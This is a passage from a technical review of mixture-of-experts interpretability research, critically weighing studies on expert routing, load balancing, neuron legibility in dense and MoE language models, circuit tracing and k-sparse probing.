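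In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, activated nearly the same experts for an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon as for a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard problems. To see how general this was, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick used one handwritten paragraph to find the 12 busiest of the 32 experts in each late layer, and removed the other 20. Doing this in the last two layers raised the model's prediction error on prompts by less than 10% across four topics. The error rose substantially when the test included the model's responses, so the removed experts were important for those.

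They suspect that the fixed format of the model's responses causes the collapse. Gpt-oss-20b begins its answers with the same few formatting tokens whatever the question, and its last layers may already be preparing them. Removing the formatting that normally surrounds a prompt weakened the effect. ERNIE-4.5, a Baidu model that isn't trained for long reasoning, didn't show a comparable collapse. The collapse therefore depends on the model and prompt, and its suspected cause is fairly simple. It still shows that a routing record can mislead someone who assumes that experts reflect the topic.

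The explanation fits an earlier finding about OLMoE, a model with 64 experts per layer that uses eight per token. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) reported that in later layers, the choice of experts depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the token it has just read. Context also affects the choice. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" was routed to much the same experts in everyday and programming contexts in the first layer, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. *OpenMoE* (2024) had reported that routing mostly doesn't depend on context, a result Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute to insufficient training.

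### The Standing Committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also challenge the idea that experts specialize. They ran three MoE models on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Park and colleagues used to test Monet, and grouped its 57 subjects into nine areas, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each area and layer, they averaged the router's softmax values and listed the experts with the highest averages, as many as the model uses per token. They then measured how much the lists overlapped between areas.

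The mean Jaccard similarity was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight experts with seven in common have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78, so a typical pair of areas shared seven or all eight of its top experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues call the most consistent of these experts the "Standing Committee". An expert qualifies if it is on the list in more than 80% of the areas and no other candidate beats it on both average rank and steadiness of rank.

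| Model | Experts used / available | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight | Layers where the share exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 / 64 | 1–3 | 15–44% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 / 64 | 1–4 | 20–71% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 1–5 | 14–67% | 5 of 48 |

The paper describes the committee as capturing most of the routing weight, but that is true in only a minority of layers. The concentration is still striking in OLMoE's last layer, where the committee of three has 44% of the weight. Three of the model's 64 experts would have about 5% if the router used all of them equally. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's developers added two shared experts that process every token so that the others could specialize, but a committee still formed among the others.

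Wang, Xu and colleagues also looked at which tokens the committee processes. Words such as "which", "what" and "suppose" repeatedly went to the same committee members across areas, as did "the", "a" and "in". Technical terms went to many different experts. They conclude that the committee handles reasoning and syntax while other experts supply knowledge about particular subjects.

The measurement has a serious problem because, by default, the study recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions share a layout, and prompts built from them usually end with the same cue for an answer. At that point, the model is about to name an option, whether the question concerns chemistry or law. The hidden states are probably similar, and by the linear-router argument the experts will be too. The overlap of 0.87 may therefore largely reflect the format of exam questions.

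Muennighoff and colleagues, who developed OLMoE, reported results that support this suspicion. Expert use was far more even when they counted it over all the tokens in general web text. A model trained with load balancing is very unlikely to send 44% of its routing weight to three experts across ordinary text, but it could do so at one unusual position.

Wang, Xu and colleagues checked whether committees depend on the exam format by repeating the procedure on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with web text in ten languages. They again found committees of one to four experts, with 12% to 66% of the weight, and took this as confirmation. But most of the members changed with the kind of text. The exam and web-text committees share one expert in eight of the 14 layers reported and none in the other six. Chance would produce about one match in total, so the eight matches suggest that a few experts are general-purpose.

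Membership also depends on the analysis settings. Repeating the analysis on OLMoE with six experts per token instead of eight left only 39% of the original members.

They also tested what the committee does by switching off its members in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% in a representative early layer, 9% in a middle layer and 3% in a late layer, while the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. These experts clearly matter for answering exam questions, but the damage went well beyond a loss of knowledge or reasoning. Of the questions the model still answered in the late-layer test, it got only about 5% right, when guessing would give 25%. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not switch off other experts for comparison, so nobody knows whether removing equally busy experts outside the committee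 would have done as much harm.

### Whether experts specialize by subject

The same model can look specialized or unspecialized depending on the text. Muennighoff and colleagues measured how often each OLMoE expert processed tokens from different collections. If all experts were used equally, each would process 12.5% of the tokens. In the first layer, one expert processed nearly all the tokens from scientific papers on arXiv, and in many layers some experts processed far more or far less than 12.5% of the tokens from arXiv papers or GitHub code. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite similar results from the technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model.

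However, these collections differ in more than subject. Papers on arXiv are full of LaTeX, and GitHub is full of code, so an expert could separate them from other text by their symbols alone. Some of OLMoE's experts seem to specialize by vocabulary. In the eighth of its 16 layers, one expert specializes in religious words, another in words for family members, and a third in units of measurement. The measurement expert is active on both arXiv and GitHub, so counting tokens by collection alone would make it look like a science specialist. Muennighoff and colleagues accept that specialization by subject and specialization by vocabulary are closely linked, because subjects have their own words.

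Exam questions have the opposite weakness. Their constant format isolates the subject better, but at the last token the format may be nearly all that matters. Park and colleagues found that no OLMoE expert favored any MMLU subject by a factor of two. The combined evidence suggests that OLMoE's experts respond strongly to the form and vocabulary of a text, and only weakly to its subject once the form is fixed. Herbst and colleagues argue instead that experts specialize in linguistic and semantic operations, not in broad subjects or simple tokens. In October 2026, *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* still called it unclear whether pretrained models develop functional specialization.

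Part of the disagreement comes from how developers train the models. Muennighoff and colleagues found that Mixtral, an earlier MoE model, uses its experts almost evenly on every collection they tried. They suspect this is because its developers started all the experts as copies of one dense network. A more general cause is the set of tokens over which developers require load balancing.

Suppose a layer has two experts, and the training data is one passage of code and one of prose. The router sends all the code to expert 1 and all the prose to expert 2. Across both passages, each expert gets half of the tokens, so the balancing penalty has its lowest value, 2 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 1. But if the software calculates the penalty for each passage separately, one expert gets every token in the passage, and the penalty is 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2. To lower it to 1, the router must split both the code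 and the prose evenly between the experts, which removes the specialization.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that most open-source training software used the second calculation. Large models train on many processors, and each processor calculated the penalty on its own few passages, often from a single source. Qiu and colleagues changed the software to count expert use across all the processors. Before the change, no expert processed more than 15% of the tokens in code, mathematics or English literature, but afterwards many experts each processed more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. Several kinds of Chinese text shared experts, and code used almost entirely different ones.

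The models also improved. In the smallest, widening the calculation from 2 passages to 512 lowered perplexity from 7.38 to 7.20. A sample as small as the original, but drawn at random from all the processors, did about as well as the full count. This shows that the improvement came from more varied text, not from measuring expert use more accurately with a larger sample.

The timing of the change also matters, since changing the method a tenth of the way through training gave a perplexity of 7.28, which recovered only about half of the gain. Routing settles early, with up to about 60% of the final expert choices in OLMoE already in place after 1% of training.

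Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give a mathematical explanation for this. They write each hidden state in a batch as h = μ + ξ, where μ is what all the tokens share and ξ is what sets each one apart. If μ raised one expert's score more than the others, that expert would receive too many tokens. They prove, for small scores and a simplified penalty, that balancing pushes the router to a state where μ adds the same amount to every score. This doesn't change the ranking of the experts, so the router's choice doesn't depend on what the tokens have in common, such as the fact that they are all code in a batch of code.

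This is the clearest case in which the division between experts doesn't match a division between functions. Whether an expert specializes in mathematics can depend on how the developers divided the data among processors. This dependence also means that weak specialization in one model is little evidence about MoE models in general. However, Qiu and colleagues measured only how often the router chose each expert and didn't test what the experts contribute.

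Other designs encourage specialization directly. *ReMoE* (2024) replaces the usual selection of a fixed number of experts with a ReLU router, which can use more experts on some tokens than on others. In a small model with eight experts per layer, most of the standard version's experts were used about equally on six kinds of text. In the ReMoE version, one expert in the middle layer handled more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In *EMO* (2026), the router picks a pool of experts for each document and uses only those experts for its tokens. Since a document usually has one subject, groups of experts specialize without anyone labelling the data. Developers can therefore get divisions closer to human categories, but they have to train for them.

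### Counting the combinations

Experts work in groups, so even if every expert had a clear label, there would still be many possible groups to explain. A layer that activates 4 of 32 experts has 35,960 possible combinations. A layer that activates 8 of 128, as in Qwen3-30B-A3B, has about 1.4 trillion. Each layer has its own selection of experts, so the number of possible combinations multiplies with every added layer.

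These figures overstate the difficulty. Within a layer, the model adds the weighted outputs of the chosen experts, so someone who understood each expert separately would not need a new explanation for each combination. Dense layers also have many combinations. A layer with 41 ReLU neurons can have about 2.2 trillion patterns of active and inactive neurons, and real layers have thousands of neurons. Groups of experts are hard to explain mainly because the sum from one layer affects everything that later layers do, including which experts they select.

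A common reply is that models use few of the possible combinations. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) follow each token's highest-scoring expert from layer to layer and call the sequence a path. With 16 experts in each of 24 layers, about 10²⁹ paths are possible. They report that tokens cluster in a small fraction of these paths, and that some common paths are easy to describe. For example, one mostly handles punctuation, and others handle people's names or verbs such as "said" and "explained".

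Gu and colleagues' own count undermines the first claim. In an ordinary MoE model, 7.18 million tokens followed 6.26 million different paths, so most of the paths that occurred did so only once. A sample of 7.18 million tokens could never have covered more than a tiny fraction of the 10²⁹ possible paths. The entropy of the paths, a measure of how evenly tokens spread over them, was 22.2 bits, and the maximum for that many tokens is about 22.8. Although the readable paths exist, most tokens don't follow them.

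A second experiment supports the reply better. Gu and colleagues built a version in which each group of four neighboring layers shares one router, which makes a token more likely to be sent to matching experts in those layers. After about 1% of training, they restricted the model to its most frequent paths. With 500 paths, it averaged 48.9% on eight benchmarks, against 48.7% with no restriction. With 100 paths it averaged 48.2%, and with 10 it averaged 46.2%. A small model can evidently do without most paths, but ordinary models use them because nothing in their training discourages it.

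Experts within a single layer also seldom form fixed groups. Muennighoff and colleagues found only a few groups of two or three experts in OLMoE that tend to activate together, such as a pair that handles connecting words like "then" and "therefore". They welcome this as a sign that the experts don't duplicate one another, but it also means that someone trying to explain the model can't reduce a layer's 64 experts to a handful of groups.

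### Losing a single theory for all units

Experts in an MoE layer usually have the same form, so one theory can cover all of them. Networks whose units differ in form lack this advantage. Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards NeuroAI*, note that existing theory mostly concerns the simplest neuron, which applies one nonlinear function to the sum of its weighted inputs. They call the approach behind ordinary networks "one-for-all" because a single type of neuron can in principle approximate a very wide class of functions. They expect networks with many types of neuron to be harder to analyze theoretically, because each type suits particular problems and this universality is lost.

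In the superposition example, features B and C could share a neuron in opposite directions because ReLU turned the unwanted reading of −0.8 into zero. A unit that squared its input would turn −0.8 into 0.64, which is a positive reading for a feature that wasn't there. So the known results about which features can share a direction don't apply to squaring units, and researchers would have to work them out again for each new type of unit.

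Fan and colleagues still think that some new types of neuron would be easier to interpret than the standard one. Their main example is a quadratic neuron, which multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs and adds a weighted sum of the squared inputs. One can rewrite its formula so that each input has a weight that depends on the other inputs, and these weights show which parts of a given input the neuron is relying on. In a network that diagnoses faulty bearings from their vibrations, the weights picked out the faulty stretches of the signal. A standard neuron's weights are fixed, so they can't show this. But the quadratic neuron's weights show only which parts of the signal it relies on, and a person still has to work out what it detects there.

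## The case that legibility does not depend on having distinct units

Both cases so far assume that the neurons of an ordinary dense network are mostly unreadable. In 2026, researchers at several organizations disputed this, arguing that ordinary neurons are far more legible than the field believed and that much of the apparent mess came from weak tools and from flaws in architecture and training. If they are right, a network does not need different kinds of unit to be legible.

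These researchers argue about neurons in general, so applying their arguments to heterogeneous networks is an inference. The closest to a direct statement is Cammarata's remark that dense and MoE models "seem roughly similar". The inference is reasonable because specialized experts were supposed to make neurons cleaner by reducing superposition. If superposition isn't what makes neurons look polysemantic, there is much less for the experts to fix, though they might still make readable neurons somewhat cleaner.

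### Re-reading the cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), written at OpenAI, introduced superposition with a circuit from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that also contained the well-known cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata, who has since moved to Goodfire, now rejects the belief he helped establish. In an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that he and others misread both examples.

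According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, he now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. On this reading, the neuron has one feature, and the mistake was to describe it in terms of objects instead of shapes. If the new label is right, other V-shaped things should activate the neuron and a cat seen from behind should not. The label needs such tests because almost any two things share some property, so a property found afterwards is convincing only if it predicts new cases.

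In *Zoom In*, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons and reading it back out later, as the toy network does with B and C. But Cammarata now reports that no later neuron in InceptionV1 reads that combination of dog neurons. Without such a neuron, there is no reason to call the pattern storage. Cammarata also says that this is the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example.

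He explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one feature extends to a related one, and from there to another. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

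Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which features share a neuron. Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, regardless of what they mean. Under recursive generalization, each new feature a neuron responds to should be close to one it already responded to. Cammarata tested this by retraining InceptionV1 in its original form and following the least legible neurons he could find. They came to respond to features close to their earlier ones, as his account predicts.

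This makes the neuron's history less arbitrary, but it doesn't necessarily make the finished neuron easy to describe. A long enough chain of sensible steps can connect two things that have nothing in common, and "iy" and "do it yourself" have almost nothing in common after only two steps. To predict when the neuron is active, a reader would still have to list both things it responds to.

### InceptionV1's last layer

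When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the result look worse than it was. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements designed to help deep networks learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer are "easily interpretable".

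That is a researcher's judgement, not a score on a prediction test, though Cammarata has put the network online for others to browse. The difference between almost none and almost all is too large to explain by generous judging, but the better tools account for an unknown part of it. The rest of the gain came from ordinary design changes, not from dividing the network into specialized kinds of unit. The original InceptionV1 already had parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and its last layer was still almost unreadable.

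This layer is also an unusually easy place to find clean neurons. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into about 1,000 categories, and its last layer has 1,024 neurons, so it has little need to use one neuron for several categories. The smaller versions that Cammarata trained are a better test. If a network combines unrelated concepts in one neuron when it runs out of neurons, smaller networks should have more of these mixed neurons. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, he found instead that the neurons of smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one might have separate neurons for many specific cars. Language models deal with vastly more than 1,000 categories, so these results don't settle whether the same is true of them.

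### Counting a neuron's jobs in language models

Earlier counts of interpretable neurons in language models were very low. Cammarata recalls two from 2023. In one, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The other, from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

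His own estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open dense model. Because neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, he counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

An automated tool first judged neurons by the contexts in which they were active, and people then examined some of the judgements more closely. The tool made mistakes, such as giving a neuron for the Titanic several "unrelated jobs". That neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata examined small samples more closely, counting only strong activations, and estimates that closer to 97% of poles are free of arbitrary mixtures.

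He acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold. Counting weaker activations adds more functions, so that the Titanic neuron also responds to voyages in general and the steam engines of the period. He doesn't think a single score matters much, and included one because early readers felt lost without it.

The jump from 1.7% to 90% therefore can't be read as a measure of progress. The models and the tools are better, but the question has changed as well. The newer count splits each neuron in two and accepts related offshoots. A neuron with one job on each side counts as two clean poles, even if the two jobs are unrelated and a person reading the whole neuron would call it polysemantic. The second neuron in the toy example is exactly like this, with B on the positive side and C on the negative. It would count as two clean poles, although it is a textbook case of superposition. (In larger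 networks, features can also overlap at other angles, which counting poles would not hide.)

Even if the estimate is correct, it leaves many neurons unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, and 2–4% of those poles is about 65,000 to 130,000. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, announces a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

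Tigges and other colleagues of Cammarata published a more careful study in November. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it are similar. They then grouped the neuron's activations into "modes", each of which is one role in the computation. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, including a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

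They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection.** A second model read the description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.
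- **Writing new text.** From the description, a model wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is an easy test. The word "Colorado" alone would separate most of the Colorado neuron's passages from random ones, and a description that left out tornadoes would lose almost no points. The simulation result is more impressive, since the description has to predict how active the neuron is on each token, and the score depends on what the model then does. But both results are for strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues find that neurons are easiest to describe. And because both come from an MoE model, they can't show on their own that neurons are equally legible without experts.

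### Tracing a circuit through neurons

The best evidence from a dense model concerns circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons it takes to control a simple behaviour, and whether fewer SAE features would be enough. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard test of subject–verb agreement, in which the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries".

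To find the neurons that matter, they gave each one a score:

score = (v − v′) × slope

Here v is the neuron's activation on the original sentence, and v′ is its activation on the same sentence with the noun switched between singular and plural. The slope is how much the model's preference for the right verb changes per unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 2 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and the slope is 0.4, its score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. The neurons with the highest scores form the circuit.

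The slope is hard to estimate because a deep network's output curves and levels off in many places. The usual method averages the slope over several points between the two sentences. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which holds parts of the calculation fixed, such as the attention weights, so that the rest becomes nearly linear and one calculation is enough. They used this simplified model only for scoring and tested the circuits on the original model.

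The test sets every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and checks how much of the model's preference survives:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

In this formula, m is the margin by which the model prefers the right verb, and "nothing" means the model with every neuron set to its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0 for "nothing", faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, is the score when only the circuit's neurons are set to their averages. For a perfect circuit, this would reduce m to its "nothing" value and give a score of 0.

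About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. These numbers are very small for a model with about 459,000 neurons, especially since a neuron used at two positions in the sentence counts twice. Circuits built from SAE features were not appreciably smaller.

Earlier studies found neurons much worse than SAE features, partly because they treated the feed-forward layer's output, after W₂, as the neurons. Each entry of that output is a sum over all the neurons in the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, 14,336 neurons feed into 4,096 entries, so one active neuron changes nearly every entry. Using the activations before W₂ made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and RelP closed the rest of the gap with SAE features. This is good evidence that some of the difficulty in interpreting neurons came from the tools. The model is dense, so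 the improvement did not depend on experts.

However, the 100 neurons determine only which of two forms of one verb the model predicts. The averages preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next. By inneratom-ai's measurements, keeping a model's predictions nearly unchanged in general takes far more neurons, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest.

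A small circuit may also be hard to interpret, because the test measures how many neurons it contains, not what they represent. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues used questions that require a model to get from a city to its state and then from the state to its capital. They found small sets of neurons for the separate steps, such as city to state, and changed the model's answer by altering them. This is much closer to an explanation, although people already knew the steps of the task.

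### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic studied neurons by looking at their effects on the model's output. Their "John" neuron shows why this can help, since an automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

They read a neuron's output with a tool called the J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes how to build one: nudge the residual stream at some layer, record how the final layer changes, and average the response over many positions and prompts. The averages form a matrix J. For a neuron that adds the vector w, the effect on each word in the vocabulary is roughly

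word scores = U J w

where U is the matrix that turns the final layer into scores for words. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared their experts' output vectors with words directly, which leaves out what later layers do to those vectors. The J-lens includes the later layers' average effect, although in a particular text the effect may differ from the average.

With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative would not count, because it never adds both together. Their result is evidence against neurons whose single output vector mixes unrelated concepts, but it is weaker evidence about how many roles a neuron has across all its inputs.

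They tested two other common objections to neurons. One is that a vector's meaning changes from layer to layer, so a label from layer 10 would be useless for comparing a neuron there with one in layer 20. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. The other is that facts are spread over many neurons. This turned out to be true, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still see what they contribute.

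### Describing the neurons and understanding the computation

Some researchers were enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay, and one called it the most important AI paper of the year, but others responded coldly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in the work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

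MIT Technology Review collected the main objections, which *Media Monitor* summarizes. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and said the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Nanda's team had already given up on fully reverse-engineering models in favour of more direct safety problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, so cleaner neurons would probably change its plans less than most teams' plans.

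Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said that the work is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Potts's charge of a hunch is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap have published measurements. It is harder to say whether readable neurons make any real problem easier, though Shone and Dunlap do use them to detect harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The measurements don't answer Hilton's objection. There is no agreed unit for counting understanding, so the 0.01% figure is more a rhetorical point than a measurement. But it is compatible with 90% of poles having one main job, because knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain how the neurons together produce an answer.

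Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that weights can be hard to read even when the units they connect are clear. Suppose the residual stream has only two entries. A neuron for French text adds (1, 0), a neuron for baseball adds (0.6, 0.8), and a later neuron for French verbs reads along (1, 0). The verb neuron's connection from the French neuron has strength 1, and its connection from the baseball neuron has strength 0.6. If the verb neuron needs an input above 0.7 to activate, baseball alone never activates it. All three neurons have simple labels, but someone reading the weights would conclude that baseball helps to produce French verbs.

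Real models have far more neurons than entries in the residual stream, so accidental connections like this are unavoidable. Turner and colleagues recall that many of the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. Tracing a circuit on particular sentences avoids much of the problem because it includes only the neurons that matter for those sentences, but the resulting explanation may not hold for others.

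That limitation is serious if the purpose is safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire texts, notes that researchers took up this work largely to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen, including in situations unlike the training data. How legible a neuron seems depends on the texts used to examine it, and a sample of ordinary text can easily miss roles as rare as the Colorado neuron's tornado role.

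## Are neurons inside experts cleaner than neurons in dense layers?

If specialized units reduce superposition, neurons inside experts should be cleaner than neurons in dense layers. The toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues support this for feature directions, though not for single neurons. If dense neurons are already mostly clean, as Cammarata holds, there should be little difference. Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probing to compare the two kinds of neuron in trained language models.

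### Probing with a few neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can draw on thousands of neurons at once, so its success says little about any one of them. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, therefore limited the probe to k neurons. The version that Herbst and colleagues use has three steps:

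1. For each neuron, find the mean activation on tokens that have the concept and on tokens that don't, and take the difference between the two means, ignoring its sign.
2. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences.
3. Train a classifier that sees only those k neurons, and calculate its F1 score on tokens held back from training.

Here is a small example with three neurons, four tokens inside a formula and four other tokens.

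| Neuron | Activations inside a formula | Activations elsewhere | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |
| B | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 0, −1 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

With k = 1, the probe uses only neuron A. If it marks every token on which A is above 1, it finds three of the four formula tokens and wrongly marks one other token, so its F1 score is 0.75. With k = 2, it can add A and B. The sums are 3, 2, 2 and 3 inside the formula and 1, 1, 0 and 1 elsewhere, so a cut-off of 1.5 classifies every token correctly and raises F1 to 1. Neuron C can't help because it is equally active on every token, even though it is the most active of the three.

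In this example, the model needs two neurons to represent the concept. If one neuron had been active on all the formula tokens and no other tokens, the probe would have scored 1 with k = 1. A high score at k = 1 suggests a dedicated neuron, while a large improvement at higher k suggests that several neurons together represent the concept.

Probing can show that a neuron detects a concept, but not that it responds only to that concept. Gurnee and colleagues probed seven dense models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For compound words such as "social security", they found many individual neurons that were almost perfect detectors within the probing data. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons were active for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Another neuron detected the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations.

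A low score at k = 1 is also ambiguous. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a model might represent a living female soccer player with three clean neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A probe would then need k = 3 even though none of the neurons is polysemantic.

They also found neurons in dense models that look dedicated to French text, code in the Go language or US patents. Fixing a single neuron at zero in the smallest model raised its loss, or prediction error, by 8% on French text and barely changed it on other text. In the largest model, the same kind of test raised the loss by only 0.2%.

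### Twelve models and 58 concepts

Herbst and colleagues tested six dense and six MoE models on 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX concepts, 20 programming concepts and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. They collected 5,000 tokens per concept, half of them with the concept. They trained probes on every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models, with k doubling from 1 to 64, and reported the best result for each concept.

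The experts scored higher in nearly every comparison, across all four groups of concepts. The gap was largest at k = 1, where experts often scored close to 1 and dense models scored much lower. Dense models' scores also varied more, and they hardly seemed to represent some concepts.

The MoE models' larger total number of weights can't fully explain the gap. Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B. Both have about seven billion weights, but OLMoE uses only about one billion per token. OLMoE still scored significantly higher.

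However, OLMoE has about three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B. OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts of 1,024 neurons each, or about 1.05 million neurons, while OLMo-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or about 352,000. As in the chess test of MoE-X, picking the best neuron for each concept favors the model with more neurons. OLMoE is also newer and was trained on different data.

Herbst and colleagues also report that neurons become cleaner as routing becomes sparser. Mixtral-8x7B (active share 0.25) did better than its dense counterparts but noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 0.06). The number of neurons explains little of this difference, since Mixtral's experts have about 3.7 million in total and Qwen3-30B-A3B's have about 4.7 million. But Mixtral is unusual in other ways. Its developers may have started its experts as copies of one dense network, each expert has 14,336 neurons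 compared with 768 in each Qwen3 expert, and Herbst and colleagues ran it at a lower numerical precision than the other models. With only six MoE models in the study, the effect of active share is hard to separate from the effects of such differences.

### How the router's sorting affects the scores

A larger problem with the comparison is that Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it, but tested dense layers on all tokens. This can raise an expert's score even if its neurons are no cleaner than those in dense layers.

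Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model might replace one neuron for capital letters with several narrower ones, for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. If these three uses are equally common, a probe that uses only the abbreviation neuron detects a third of the capitals, and its F1 is 0.5 even with no false positives. If the same neuron were in an expert that receives abbreviations but no other capitals, the probe would detect every capital among that expert's tokens, and its F1 would be 1, even though the neuron had not changed.

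Sorting tokens among experts also changes how common a concept is in each expert's tokens. Herbst and colleagues do not describe rebalancing the tokens after removing those that went to other experts. If 90% of an expert's remaining tokens had the concept, a probe that ignored the neurons and marked every token would score 0.95, against 0.67 on the balanced tokens used for dense layers. Choosing the best expert for each concept tends to favor experts that receive mostly tokens with that concept. Probes on those experts could score as well with k = 1 as with k = 64, which is the pattern Herbst and colleagues attribute to monosemantic neurons.

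Finally, the MoE models have more chances to score well by luck, because the best score comes from 6,144 experts (48 layers of 128) in Qwen3-30B-A3B but from only 36 layers in the dense Qwen3-4B. Each expert is also tested on fewer tokens. An average expert receives about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves 78 for the test, while a dense layer has 1,250. If every probe guessed at random, the best of the 6,144 would get about 71% of its test tokens right, and the best of the 36 about 53%. Herbst and colleagues don't describe using a separate set of tokens to choose the best expert, so luck probably still raises the scores somewhat. Luck alone couldn't produce scores close to 1, but the other two effects could.

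All three effects should generally be stronger in models with sparser routing and more experts. Mixtral has 256 experts that each receive about a quarter of the tokens, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 that each receive about a sixteenth. The trend towards cleaner neurons might therefore appear even if neurons in both models were equally clean.

Herbst and colleagues filtered the tokens to measure neurons only on the inputs they process. This is reasonable, because a neuron in an expert never runs on anything else, but it means that the score reflects both the router and the neuron. Someone who labels the neuron "capital letters" will predict its activity correctly only if they also know that the router doesn't send it all-caps constants from code or words written in all caps for emphasis.

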